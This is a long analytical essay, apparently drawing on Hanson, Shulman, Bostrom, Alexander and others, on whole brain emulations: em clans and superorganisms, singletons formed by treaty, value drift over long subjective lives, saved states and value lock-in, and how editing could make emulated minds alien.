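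In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects ems to trust their clans more than people trust their families or identical twins, and he expects clans to act as units in finance, politics and wage negotiations. But he also expects ems to need strong policies against clan nepotism. A manager who hires her own copies over better-qualified outsiders makes her firm less productive, and greater loyalty to them makes the problem worse. Selection between firms could therefore act against the loyalties that help a clan deal with outsiders.

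Most of the premises that Shulman and Hanson dispute are claims that experiments on ems could test.

| Premise | Shulman | Hanson | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping values uniform is cheap | Test one state, then restart from it often | Finding and correcting differences may be expensive | Give copies of one tested state different jobs for a year, then measure how far their loyalties differ and what it costs to find out |
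| Templates can replace experience | Save new states after the em has learned the task | A single template loses specialised skills and innovation | Compare the output of copies that restart daily with that of copies that keep learning, job by job |
| The gains require devotion | Self-concerned ems would try to escape deletion | Contracts and property are enough | Hire ordinary ems for short lives by contract and count how many resist at the end |
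| Loyalty has little cost | Training can strengthen it | It would make minds less agile | Give the most loyal copies unfamiliar problems and compare them with the original |
| Large groups can share aims | Copies have the same motives in any number | Values are shared mainly on small scales | See whether members still make sacrifices for distant copies as a clan grows from a thousand to a billion |

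### How superorganisms could produce a singleton

On Shulman's account, superorganisms with different values could form a singleton by treaty, without one clan taking over the world. This makes Hanson's point about scale less damaging. Within one country, a government could have as many officials as other residents, all copies of a single tested em. Two governments that distrust each other would have more trouble enforcing an agreement, such as a ban on a dangerous technology.

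Shulman proposes inspection teams that contain copies from every government in the agreement. The team would run inside an open-source program that protected its members from tampering, and would examine the host country for violations. Each member would have its own way to alert the world. The hosts might fear spying, so the team could send only short, public messages, and its members would regularly return to their saved states and forget what they had seen. If a team could report only "violation" or "no violation" once a day, its messages could carry at most 365 bits a year, or about 46 bytes, which is far too little for the plans of a weapon. Hanson describes a similar sealed "safe" in which copies examine a secret and send out a single bit.

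The scheme would leave some problems of trust unsolved. An open-source program is only as safe as the computer that runs it, and the host might supply false sensor data or hide machines from the team. But human inspectors face these problems too, and unlike emulations, they can't be made to forget a host's secrets.

If more governments joined, the same methods could connect many superorganisms into a singleton. Shulman relates this to two dangers that Bostrom had described. Emulations with objectionable values might take over the world, and superorganisms would increase this risk because they make any singleton easier to form. Competition might also eliminate happiness, humour and conscious experience, but superorganisms would make this less likely because a singleton could stop the competition.

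The second danger could become severe if falling behind means falling below subsistence. A group may then have to adopt any alteration that raises output, even one that risks insanity or a change of values. If groups then spread into space, those that put nearly all their resources into reaching new places first might claim most of them, leaving few resources for lives worth living. A singleton could prevent this only if it formed before the colonists were too far apart to govern. Shulman finds it plausible that emulations would try to form one in time.

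A singleton would preserve the values its founders had when it formed. If they had first come through a long period of intense competition, those values might already be disastrous by human standards. This is one reason Shulman advises selecting early emulations for benevolence. The competition that produces strong superorganisms could also make them less suitable as founders, so a singleton with well-chosen first members would have a better chance of preserving human values if it formed early.

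### Minds that are physically joined

The members of a superorganism are still separate minds, and each has to ask another member, or read its notes, to learn what it knows. In *Coalescing Minds* (2012), Kaj Sotala and Harri Valpola consider linking two or more brains with artificial connections. The effect could range from better communication to turning the minds into one, which they compare to a split-brain operation in reverse. In that operation, surgeons treat severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. In experiments afterwards, one half can often respond to things that the other has not seen.

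Sotala and Valpola suggest that minds might join through an exocortex, an artificial extension that works with a brain as closely as the brain's own parts work together. They also think people might share memories without merging permanently, and that the borders of personal identity might eventually become loose or even unnecessary. Hanson's scenario rules out merged minds and allows only a weaker connection. He expects ems to read the surface of each other's minds by putting matching brain areas into matching states of activity.

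The effect on character would depend on how much the minds shared. Suppose the cautious accountant from earlier joins with a bold investor. If they only exchange thoughts, each keeps her own temperament, though neither can easily hide her motives. If they share memories, the accountant remembers winning large bets she never made, and may become less cautious. If they merge completely, a single set of dispositions replaces the original two, and it might not be an average of them. The merged mind could be cautious about family and bold about money, or one woman's habits could prevail in everything.

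Close copies would probably be the easiest minds to join, because their brains have the same layout and a program could connect each neuron to its counterpart. Joining would also change them least, because they start with almost the same character. It could answer Hanson's objection about lost learning. If a lawyer who had specialised in patents could share her memories with copies who had specialised in tax, the clan would not have to choose between uniform values and specialised skills.

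A superorganism also requires values that a joined mind does not, because it works only if its members are willing to be deleted for the group. A fully joined mind has no separate members to persuade, and it could be as selfish and as afraid of death as the people who formed it.

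## How values change over long subjective lives, and how saved states can hold them still

An em that keeps running will change even if nobody edits it, because it learns, forgets, makes friends and reconsiders its life, as the scanned person would have done. This is partly why members of Shulman's superorganisms accept deletion after a short time.

### A century in a month

On the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson estimates that the typical em would run at 1,000 times human speed and so live through roughly a century in each calendar month. If the accountant who wants above all to provide for her children is scanned on her daughter's tenth birthday, her em will, at that speed, have lived another 1,000 subjective years by the daughter's eleventh. When they talk, a ten-second pause by the daughter will last almost three hours for the em.

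Distance would also cut fast ems off from others. Hanson calculates that ems at this speed must be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. Light travels that distance and back in a ten-thousandth of a second, which feels to them like a tenth of a second. A signal to the far side of the Earth and back would seem to take over two minutes. He also expects ems to settle into a few standard speeds, each about eight times the next, so a conversation that lasted an hour for an em in the next slower group would last eight hours for a fast em. Most of a fast em's friends would therefore live nearby and run at the same speed, and they could all change their values together without outsiders noticing.

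Most ems would be spurs, which end before they can change much. But each spur starts with the values its original has when copied, so a slow change in one long-lived em would pass to all its later copies. Competition could also select among the changed values. Hanson wrote in 1994 that once the volunteers with the most extreme values had become dominant, values could evolve further only as fast as they drift with age or adjust to extreme circumstances. For example, if one of a thousand long-lived lawyers came to want even less leisure than the rest, clients could switch to copies of her.

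### Whether minds wear out

Hanson doubts that an em could keep working for 1,000 subjective years. In 1994 he suggested that after a few hundred or a few thousand years, ems might go mad in some unknown way or become less and less able to learn. In *The Age of Em* they retire within a few subjective centuries, and in MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016) he estimates that their useful careers last perhaps one century. He has no measurements to choose between these figures, and in *More Than Death, Fear Decay* he calls his estimate of a few centuries a guess.

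His reason is that experience makes a mind fit its circumstances more and more closely. On Minds Almost Meeting, another podcast, he says that adapting to very specific circumstances usually makes it harder to adapt to others later. He thinks the same happens to software. The more often engineers update a large program, the harder it becomes to change, until they have to replace it.

In *Would an artificial intelligence “grow old”?*, Lemire (2015) disputes this. He thinks old programs fail mostly because people stop maintaining them, so they no longer fit the systems around them. *Why Does Software Rot?*, a post on Hanson's blog, includes the counterexample of Linux. Linus Torvalds wrote its core to run on one kind of personal computer, and after heavy updating it runs Android phones and much of the internet. But Linux is one of the programs that survived. Its engineers can also rewrite any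 part that gets in their way, whereas nobody in Hanson's scenario understands an em's brain well enough to do that.

A reader makes a different objection in the discussion *Can you think of exceptions?*. The reader argues that muscle and liver cells also decline with age, although their tasks never change, so the brain probably ages for the same biological reasons. The reader adds that neural networks do not seem to rot in the way that programs written by people do. If this is right, an em built without cell decay might stay flexible far longer than Hanson expects. Studies of humans cannot settle the question, because every old mind that psychologists have studied was also in an old brain.

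Whether ems become rigid with age affects their values as well as their careers. An em that becomes rigid would presumably keep its opinions too, so its values would drift mostly early in its life. An em that stays flexible can keep changing for as long as it runs. Retirement would slow this drift in either case, at least in calendar time. A retired em running at a thousandth of human speed ages one subjective year every 1,000 calendar years.

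### What human lives can show

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman list four common causes of changing values: physical conditions such as hunger, age, social pressure, and new information or arguments. An em's makers could remove hunger and perhaps some effects of age, but they could hardly shield an em that works with other people from social pressure or new information.

Psychologists have measured how much adults change by testing the same people repeatedly. *Personality Stability and Change* (Bleidorn et al., 2022) combined many such studies. One analysis, of about 178,000 people, examined whether people keep their rank on a trait, for example whether the most anxious person in a group stays the most anxious. Ranks became steadier through childhood and adolescence, but hardly any steadier after about 25. A second analysis, of about 243,000 people, found that average scores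 also shift with age and that people tend to become more emotionally stable.

Based on research of this kind, Hanson expects older ems to lie less, commit fewer crimes and be more trusting, composed and agreeable. The results are less informative about drift in values, because ranks stay the same if everyone changes by the same amount, as ems in the same job might well do. The studies also measured traits such as anxiety rather than what people want, which can change separately.

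People also underestimate how much they will change. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), in *The End of History Illusion*, asked more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 about their personalities, values and preferences. Some reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people reported more change than slightly younger people predicted. A volunteer who is sure she will always love her children is therefore probably too confident about her values in general, though the study is little evidence about that particular attachment.

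Ems would have a better way to predict how they will change because, as Hanson notes, they could watch older copies of themselves in the same jobs. A lawyer who wonders how thirty more years of contract work would change her could visit a copy who has already done it. This works only up to the age of the oldest copy.

None of this evidence covers a span as long as a thousand years. Suppose researchers could measure how closely a person's values resemble her values at the time of the scan, from 100% for identical to 0% for no resemblance. The table shows two simple patterns. In the first, she loses 1% of the remaining resemblance every year, so 0.99ᵗ is left after t years. In the second, change slows down and half the resemblance is permanent, so 0.5 + 0.5e^(−t/40) is left.

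| Subjective years since the scan | Likeness if 1% goes every year | Likeness if half is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 89% |
| 20 | 82% | 80% |
| 50 | 61% | 64% |
| 100 | 37% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 50% |

For the first fifty years the two patterns stay within four percentage points of each other, a gap that ordinary measurement error could easily hide, so data from a study lasting an entire adult life could fit both. After 1,000 years, an em that followed the first pattern would have almost none of its original values, while one that followed the second would still have half. Ems could supply the missing data quickly, since a study of 500 subjective years takes six months at 1,000 times human speed.

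### Whether a changed em would still care about its original

Some values might survive a lot of drift. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, the AI researcher Cole Wyeth (2025) defends "weak upload sufficiency", the claim that a typical emulation cares "at least a little bit" about its original. If an emulation of a psychologically normal person came to rule the world, he expects it to protect its original and try to improve her life. He allows that someone could destroy this attachment by running the emulation 10,000 times faster than everything around it until it went insane. At that speed, the emulation would experience about 27 years in one calendar day.

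Wyeth also considers a stronger claim, that an emulation could want almost exactly what its original wants. He thinks this is roughly true of some people but doubts that it would last. Unless someone prevented it, the emulation would drift from its original and would have to keep studying her to know what she wanted. He suspects that the close agreement would eventually shrink to the weak kind of concern, or in some cases to something worse.

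A reader objected that his own values had changed in just ten years, so a fast copy would soon diverge from him. Wyeth replied that people usually endorse the changes in their values, and that he feels protective towards the person he was 10 or 15 years ago. The reader thought this endorsement meant very little. He guessed that about 70% of it came from people judging by their current values, another 20% from a habit of justifying past decisions, and only 10% from changes the earlier self would have approved of. He could easily imagine being horrified by a version of himself hundreds of years on.

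Wyeth answered, "Skill issue, past me endorses current me." The reader pointed out that a child of four or five would want him to spend his money on sweets and toys. Wyeth said he had wanted to play with swords at that age and still does, and that minds become much more stable once they mature. The reader agreed that change slows, but said preferences still shift over decades and people predict these shifts badly.

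The reader is right that approval in hindsight proves little, because a person who had drifted into cruelty might approve of that too. But his objection does not refute the weak claim. An em could lose its religion, politics and taste in music and still not want its original to die. The claim fails only if that attachment fades, and neither of them offers evidence about how long it would last. Parents usually care about their children for life, but they also keep seeing them. The accountant's em might have heard from her original for only a few minutes in each subjective year.

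Saved states would allow a fairer test of whether values have changed than anyone's memory. The makers could restart the accountant as she was on the day of the scan, introduce her to the em that had lived for another 300 years, and ask whether she approved of it. If she were horrified, the later em would clearly have departed from her values, though it might have learned something that she would accept if she had lived through it herself. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes similar checks, in which an earlier version judges an honest summary of what a later one wants.

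### Restarting before drift sets in

The simplest way to prevent drift is to limit how long each em runs. The makers save an em when its training is complete, run it for, say, ten subjective years, then retire or delete it and start again from the saved state. Owners can preserve the saved file almost indefinitely by keeping copies in many places and comparing them to correct random errors. Employers might do much of this for their own reasons, since Hanson suggests that if old minds lose the ability to learn, firms would invest only in training saved states below some critical age.

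Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could start a fresh copy of an em for each important decision, brief the copy on the facts and let it judge by its original values. The order of the briefing might influence the copy's judgment, so several fresh copies could hear the evidence in different orders and then compare their conclusions. Ems whose work requires years of experience could keep running instead of restarting often, while fresher copies supervised them and tested their loyalty.

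Voting among copies could correct random drift in their values. If each of eleven copies independently has a 10% chance of having drifted on some question, the chance that a majority has drifted is about 0.03%. Voting would not correct drift with a shared cause, such as a persuasive book that all eleven have read.

Restarting from a saved state loses whatever the emulation learned after the save. Lemire's account of why old programs fail applies well here, because the file stays intact while the world changes. Suppose each copy runs for ten subjective years before a fresh one replaces it, and each decade adds three months of material that every later copy must learn before it can work. The first replacement would spend three months of its ten years catching up, the twentieth five years, and the fortieth all ten. At 1,000 times human speed, the fortieth would start less than five calendar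 months after the first copy did.

The makers could avoid this by saving a new state each decade, after the em has caught up, but then small changes would accumulate. If each saved state keeps 99% of the previous one's likeness to the original, the hundredth keeps only about 37%, and tests too coarse to detect a 1% difference would miss the change at every step. To detect the accumulated change, testers would have to compare each new state with the first one as well as the previous one. They would also have to distinguish drift from new knowledge, which may be hard in human minds.

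Some changes are also worth having. An em scanned with a prejudice might grow out of it after fifty years among people it had despised. A restart would bring the prejudice back, and the em would lose its friendships. *AGI and Lock-in* warns that frequently resetting human minds could raise severe ethical problems.

### Who holds the saved states

Whoever controls an emulation's saved states can choose which version of the person to run. An employer could restart a worker from the week before she began to doubt the firm, and she would not remember doubting it. He could also change her mind by restarting her repeatedly, without editing anything. If an argument for accepting lower pay has a 5% chance of persuading her each time, and small differences in delivery make the attempts independent, a hundred attempts from the same saved state give a 99.4% chance of persuading her at least once. He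 could then keep the copy that agreed, which would remember having only one conversation and choosing freely.

An em that held its own saved states could use them to keep its future selves to its current values. For example, an accountant could arrange to retire any copy of herself that stopped supporting her children and replace it with a new copy from the day of her scan. The retiring copy might object that its new aims were just as sincere as hers, but the objection would make no difference if she controlled the file.

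Another reader of Wyeth's post feared that people would run private servers full of emulations and secretly do whatever they liked to them. He doubted that governments would protect emulations for long, because emulations on such servers could not rise up against a government that failed them. Wyeth thought nobody could predict the future that precisely, and hoped that well-chosen early emulations would shape its laws and culture. Saved states make the reader's worry more serious, because an owner could respond to the first sign of resistance by restarting every emulation from a copy saved the day before.

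### Whether values could become permanent

The largest use of saved states would be to keep a whole society's values from changing. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say values are locked in when everyone powerful holds values from a much smaller range than was once possible, and is very unlikely ever to adopt others. They argue that advanced AI would make it feasible to preserve detailed values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls their work the best extended discussion of the subject.

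Emulations matter to the argument because a stored mind, unlike a text, can answer new questions. The writers of the Bible left no instructions about technologies they never imagined, and nobody can ask them now. If the founders of a state left saved emulations of themselves, later officials could restart the emulations and ask them about any dilemma.

A restarted founder would also solve the problem of succession. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Caplan's view that the deaths of leaders were the main cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. It also cites Sandberg's estimate that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. If Sandberg is right, a lasting regime would need not only an immortal ruler but also loyal officials, soldiers and police, such as the uniform copies Shulman describes.

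Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do not rely mainly on emulations. They expect AI written from scratch to arrive sooner and to be easier to keep stable than human minds. They argue that lock-in is feasible, not that anyone will choose it. They are more confident about storing information than about whether minds that go on learning would keep the same goals. Holden Karnofsky, who made lock-in part of his "most important century" series, is more critical of his own case. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he lists lock-in among the series' weakest points and calls his main treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

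Hanson doubts that any mind could last forever and keep its values. He thinks people who imagine such a mind overlook how complex systems decay. Restarting a mind from a saved state would undo its decay, but the laws, records and software around it would keep accumulating changes. A founder restarted after 10,000 years might not understand their institution well enough to rule it.

A regime that feared value drift above everything else could also prevent change in the world. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe an institution that forbids any philosophy that might unsettle its values and, at the extreme, also halts technological progress, so that its stored judges never meet a question they have not already considered. This would be safe only if the institution had no serious rivals, because any competitor that kept learning would eventually overtake it.

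## How editing could make emulated minds alien

Editing could take emulations further from the people whose brains were scanned than any other process that would shape them. Experience changes an em gradually, but an editor could, for example, remove its boredom overnight and leave everything else in place. Restarting an em from a saved state preserves its values only if nobody has edited the file.

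### Degrees of strangeness

An em can be very unusual and still have entirely human motives. An em lawyer who works 12 hours a day, has no lover and wants no holidays resembles some monks and surgeons, and a biographer could explain why she lives that way.

Other ems might lack some human motives. Suppose an editor removes the cautious accountant's sexual desire, then her boredom, then her capacity for grief. Many people feel no sexual desire and don't seem alien, so the first change might not make her seem very alien either. After all three, she might still want to provide for her children, but her friends could no longer guess how she would behave on a free afternoon or at a funeral.

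Extreme editing might produce a mind with no recognisable human concerns. It could be a set of purchased mental parts that schedules computing jobs extremely well and wants none of the things that people want for their own sake. People could not predict such a mind by imagining themselves in its place, even though it might predict them accurately.

The number of edits is a poor guide to how alien the result is. Someone could keep the same aims after a hundred edits to sharpen her memory, but a single edit that removed all her concern for other people would make her dangerous and strange.

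### Editing without understanding the brain

In Hanson's scenario, nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them, but editors could still work by trial and error. An editor might make one class of neurons respond 2% more strongly to a chemical messenger, run a hundred edited copies for a subjective week, and compare their work with that of a hundred unedited copies. If the edited copies did better, she would keep the change and try another.

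Editors could also imitate drugs and surgery. In *Book Review*, Alexander expects many tweaks to simulate the effects of psychiatric drugs on a biological brain. They would be stronger and more versatile than the real drugs, because an em has no liver or heart to damage and an editor could confine the effect to one small region. He compares the editors to people who know nothing about web design but can work out how to change a page's background colour. Editors could also test each tweak on thousands of copies of one person and reload any that died. The treated and untreated copies would be identical before the test, unlike the groups in a human trial, which always differ a little.

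Suppose that one change in 1,000 helps, and that a test always passes a helpful change but also passes 5% of the others by luck. Testing 1,000 changes produces one real improvement and about 50 false ones. A second test on fresh copies leaves two or three false ones, and a third probably leaves none.

Most changes would do harm, because the parts of a working brain already suit one another and there are far more ways to disrupt them than to improve them. Hanson therefore expects little from random changes, and thinks ems' makers would know too little to choose better ones. His critics answer that people can function after surgeons remove half of the brain, and that electrical stimulation improves performance on some narrow tasks. The surgery shows that brains can survive large changes, which gives editors room to experiment, but it does not show that such changes would help. According to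 a commentator who discussed the matter with him, Hanson was not very confident that trial and error would fail to make ems more intelligent, but he doubted that any gains would change em society dramatically.

Tests of how well an em works would miss damage to traits such as affection, whether it came from a faulty scan or from editing, and repeated editing could make the damage build up. Suppose one in ten edits that raise an em's output also harms something the tests don't measure. After twenty such edits, the chance that none has done this harm is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

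The people who agreed to these trials would be unusual. Every failed change leaves a copy that may be confused, terrified or in pain until someone shuts it down, and a volunteer for 1,000 trials would have to accept hundreds of such copies. She would probably be ambitious, tolerant of risk and untroubled by deletion, and she might feel little sympathy even for herself. If the trials succeeded, the improved minds would all descend from people like her.

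The procedure would also favour copies that are willing to be edited further. If a copy can refuse, a change that makes her wary of editing ends her line, while a change that makes her keener leads to another round. After fifty rounds, the surviving line might welcome changes that the original volunteer would have rejected in horror.

### Whether a smarter mind can keep its values

Editors would most want to raise an em's intelligence. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI safety, argues that they could hardly do so without also changing what the em wants. To keep someone's values fixed while altering her brain, an editor would need to know what has to stay the same, and nobody has a theory that specifies a person's values. Rules of thumb, such as checking that she still loves her children, tend to fail once the changes take her into situations the rules don't cover. Nesov concludes that editors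 would either improve ems very little or change their values.

He also argues that such errors would not correct themselves, because an em whose values have shifted judges the shift by her new values and so has no reason to reverse it. If each edit shifts her values by a distance d in an independent direction, after n edits they are typically d√n from where they started, or 10d after 100 edits. If competition pushes every edit the same way, for example towards caring less about anything but work, the distance is nd, or 100d after 100 edits.

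Another participant in the same online discussion replied that human values have always changed, and that many people see openness to such change as part of being human. He thought that making people smarter might show them what they had wanted all along, and that a large and varied population could correct individuals who went astray. Nesov answered that a person can have a fixed wish to grow and learn without approving of every way she might change.

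His argument is persuasive for large increases in intelligence, because nobody has observed a person become several times more intelligent, but it is weaker for small ones. Coffee, glasses and a good education all make people more capable, and those people usually still love their families. An em could also have an earlier saved copy of herself judge each change, as in the test for drift, though that copy might be unable to follow the reasoning of a much more intelligent version.

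### Why emulation might be a passing stage

If editing works at all, faithful emulations may not remain the most capable minds for long. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Salamon argues that a world of emulations would not be stable. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is software that can do any mental work that people can.) Her main reason, which does not depend on editing, is that if human researchers can design AGI, emulations of them running at high speed could design it sooner. Emulation would therefore lead to AGI unless the research somehow stopped for good.

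Emulations might also change themselves. Salamon agrees with Hanson that the brain looks like spaghetti code and wasn't designed to be easy to improve. But unlike him, she concludes that "if evolution can try variations, so can we", both in the biology and in how emulations are taught. Anyone who found a version that worked could immediately copy it to all available hardware. She warns that after editing begins, "the brains can become inhuman fast".

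Evolution improved brains without anyone understanding them, so it is a better precedent for her view than for Hanson's, though it took hundreds of millions of years and natural selection eliminated an enormous number of animals. Editors could test changes faster and return to a saved state after each failure, but they would start from a brain that evolution had already greatly improved, so the easy gains may have been made.

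Salamon nonetheless thinks that developing emulations first would probably be safer than going straight to AGI. If one country were four years ahead of its rivals and ran its emulations at 1,000 times human speed, those emulations would have 4,000 subjective years to work on safety before anyone caught up. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on *Book Review*, is less optimistic. He accepts that speed would make precautions easier, but expects fierce competition among emulations, some of whom would by then have been modified in ways that gave them "weird, unethical values".

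### Minds assembled from purchased parts

Editors might eventually learn to take minds apart as well as adjust them. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes two ways competition could then remove what people value in minds. In one, "The Mindless Outsourcers", neuroscientists learn to isolate the parts of uploaded minds that perform particular functions and connect them to other minds. An upload then sees no reason to know arithmetic, because it can rent an arithmetic module whenever it does its accounts. It also rents a language module to put its thoughts into words, and finally an executive module that scans its goals and manages its life. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves are like people who knit their own cardigans. They enjoy it, but they get less done and are gradually outcompeted.

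In the other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", minds stay whole and conscious but lose most of what they enjoy. People value humour, love, games, art, friendship and sport partly for their own sake. These interests helped human ancestors reproduce, but in future the minds that multiply fastest might be those that do only repetitive work.

Both scenarios depend on a series of premises. Bostrom himself raises most of the doubts in the table.

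| Premise | Why it might be true | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers can separate mental functions and connect them to other minds. | Copying and fast connections remove limits under which the brain evolved. | A mathematics module may work only with the language and executive modules it developed alongside. |
| Minds that buy functions get more done for the same money. | Specialised modules would improve, and common standards would let them work together. | Explaining a task and checking the result can cost more than doing it. |
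| More productive minds displace the others. | Uploads could multiply in days and drive incomes down to subsistence. | Secure property could let less productive minds survive on what they own. |
| The winning minds don't need play, humour or consciousness. | These traits evolved in conditions that would no longer exist. | They may still be useful, or consciousness may come with any sufficiently capable mind. |
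| Nobody stops the process. | Each power that held back would fall behind its rivals. | Governments might coordinate. |

The premise about separating functions is the weakest, at least early on. It conflicts with Hanson's picture of the brain as an opaque box that nobody can take apart. Bostrom accepts that the most efficient unit might be about as large as a human mind, but he sees no reason to be confident of this, because the human design may be best only for minds made of living neurons in a skull.

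The stronger version of the displacement premise is that productive minds acquire everything the others own and drive them to extinction. The weaker version is that minds that still enjoy life survive in the same numbers while everyone else multiplies. If half the population enjoys life at the start and the other half doubles ten times, fewer than one mind in a thousand will enjoy life at the end. Bostrom would count that as a disaster too, because the minds that multiplied would have taken up space, energy and matter that could have supported worthwhile lives.

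Bostrom has three replies to the objection that play and humour could remain useful to uploads as ways to impress one another. Animals and people have always done apparently useless things for this purpose. Only a fit peacock can grow a huge tail, so the tail is a reliable sign of fitness, and wit might be a similar sign of intelligence. Bostrom's first reply is that much display in nature serves to attract mates, whereas uploads would reproduce by copying. Second, uploads could hire auditors to inspect their minds directly instead of relying on such signs. Third, wasteful displays are not always worth having. For example, the Kwakiutl people of the Pacific coast of North America held ceremonies in which rival chiefs destroyed great quantities of their own wealth.

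Consciousness is harder to assess, because nobody knows what produces it. Chalmers's argument about replacing neurons one at a time offers little reassurance, since it concerns a device that does exactly what the brain did, not a collection of modules with a quite different design. If no such collection felt anything, the result could be a rich and technically advanced society containing nobody who could benefit from it. Bostrom points out that corporations and states are complex agents that people generally don't believe are conscious, and that people dissolve them without remorse when they stop being useful.

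He offers this as an argument against trusting evolution to keep producing better forms of life because it has done so until now, not as a forecast. That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because even if life died out on 99.9% of planets before any thinker appeared, thinkers on the remaining planets would still look back on an unbroken history of progress. Someone who treated the five premises as independent and gave each a 50% chance of being true would put the probability that all five are true at about 3%. Even that small probability is quite a high risk of permanently losing nearly everything people care about.

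### Whether Hanson's ems are too human

Alexander thinks employers would remove traits from ems long before anyone could sell mental modules. He quotes Hanson as saying that many of the most productive ems might accept tweaks that greatly reduced their desire for sex and close relationships. Alexander replies that a high enough dose of an existing antidepressant already has this effect, and he expects such tweaks "about ten minutes" after the em era begins.

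Stimulants would come next. Their main drawbacks today, addiction and harm to health, would not matter much to an employer who could reload a worker from a saved state. If an editor could limit the effect to the brain regions that control attention, ems might become unable to let their minds wander. If a contract lawyer began thinking about philosophy at work, her employer could raise the dose instead of dismissing her.

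Employers might also control the parts of the brain that produce feelings of reward. Alexander considers this more abject than slavery, since a slave can at least hate her work. *Superintelligence 18* lists the possibility that competition would select minds that enjoyed living much like slaves. An employer who controlled reward could turn any emulation into such a mind instead of searching for one.

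The switch would have limits as a management tool. If ems controlled their own switches, some might hold them down all day and do no work, and nobody would pay for their hardware. If employers controlled the switches, they could reward only what they observed. A programmer might come to crave the moment her program passes its tests and lose interest in whether it works for customers. Employers would have the same trouble with any work whose quality is hard to judge.

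Alexander sees ems as a step towards what he calls the Ascended Economy, an idea he takes from the writer Nick Land. He imagines an electric car battery company that replaces its workers with robots, its inventor with a design program and its chief executive with a program that runs the business. Each step raises profits. Eventually banks run by software lend to companies run by software, which sell only to one another. The economy keeps growing even though no person wants anything it makes. Alexander expects ems in such an economy to be "lobotomized and drugged until they become effectively inhuman". He suspects that Hanson keeps them recognisable because readers like stories about people, and he compares this to *Star Wars* putting human pilots in its starfighters.

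In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson answers that human habits and mental parts exist because they helped our ancestors compete, so a competitive em economy would be more likely to repair and reuse them than to throw most of them out. This argument and his expectation that ems will only be tweaked both rest on his view of the brain as a tangled system. When every part depends on many others, removing one that looks useless often breaks something else. An editor who suppressed mind-wandering in emulated lawyers, for instance, might find that they no longer noticed an odd clause on the previous page.

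His argument gives editors good reason to test a part of the mind before removing it. But a part that was useful in the past may not be useful in an economy so unlike the environment in which it evolved. The peacock's tail, for example, exists because it helped peacocks compete, yet a peacock that reproduced by copying would do better without it.

The two also disagree about what makes a mind valuable. Hanson accuses Alexander of seeing value only in leisure, and argues that the people most of us admire tend to be workaholics. Alexander's complaint applies better to an em who cannot think about anything but work than to one who prefers not to. An em whose employer has edited her to think only about work has lost part of what she was, unlike a workaholic surgeon, whose motives are unusual but human.

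Some of the dispute is about timing. Hanson limits his claim to the early em era and offers no long-term assurances. But even if the whole era lasted only a year or two, as he estimates, researchers running at 1,000 times human speed would experience one or two thousand years. Their experiments would also be software, so they would run faster too. Modern neuroscience is little more than a century old and has never had subjects it could copy and restore. The brain's tangled design is a good reason to expect only tweaks at first, but not after a millennium of well-funded research.

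### Faithful copies against custom minds

A reader of Wyeth's 2025 post on uploading described the problem as a contest between two firms or governments, one that uses only faithful emulations and another that builds minds to order, giving up any resemblance to the human brain that gets in its way. In this scenario, the custom-built minds can hold a million items in mind, where a person can hold about seven. They do advanced mathematics by intuition, write complex programs at the first attempt, and split into several personalities that later rejoin. The reader asked which side would win if only one was willing to sacrifice its humanity for intelligence.

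Wyeth thought the side with faithful copies could win in several ways. Governments might outlaw reckless modification. Emulations might boost their own intelligence enough to coordinate against the danger, or a small team of early ones might act decisively to prevent it. Emulations might also learn to improve themselves while losing almost none of their human values, in which case it would be enough for most firms to follow reasonable standards at the start.

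This last suggestion works only if faithful copies have almost no competitive disadvantage. At the rates worked out earlier for competing types of em, custom minds that gained 2% on their rivals with each monthly doubling would grow from 1% of the market to half in 19 years. If they gained 20%, it would take about two years. A head start would therefore only give faithful copies time, which they would have to use to put one of Wyeth's other solutions in place.

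The reader's example also assumes that someone can build the custom minds. Engineers who could give a mind a million-item memory would understand thinking far better than people who can only copy brains, and they might not need a scanned brain at all. Emulations would then be competing with artificial intelligence written from scratch, not with minds that had once been human.

### What could slow or stop the process

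The strangest changes would take the longest to arrive because they are the hardest to make. The strength of a drug-like effect is fairly easy to adjust by trial and error, but small random changes are unlikely to produce a memory that holds a million items. This difficulty would delay all competitors alike, so it wouldn't affect which of them wins.

The ems' own wish to stay as they are could do more to limit such editing. Most scanned people would presumably not want an employer to remove their capacity for love, and their emulations would start with the same objection. Bostrom suggests that an upload who wanted to try a change could first make a copy of herself and give that copy authority to reverse the change within a set period. The copy would judge by the values they both had beforehand. But this would protect only uploads who chose to do it. Some people alive now would happily give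 up leisure or rent out their thinking if it let them multiply, and Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to keep all of them out of the population.

Governments could change which minds prosper by banning or taxing the outsourcing of mental functions. Bostrom considers a ban but thinks a tax would waste less. If a whole mind charges 100 for any task, and a rented module charges 10 for arithmetic and 80 for conversation, a ban forces clients to pay 100 for either task. A tax of 25 on each rented task raises the module's prices to 35 and 105, so clients still rent arithmetic but hire whole minds for conversation. The government can use the revenue to subsidize whole minds.

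Even without a tax, people who value human minds could pay to preserve them, but each might leave it to the others. If a million people want such minds to exist in the distant future, they may all spend their money on something else because each knows that her own contribution will make almost no difference.

Inspectors would also have trouble enforcing limits on editing. They could easily check that a new copy matched a registered file, but after a year of work every em would differ from its file. Distinguishing learning from tampering would then be as hard as distinguishing learning from drift.

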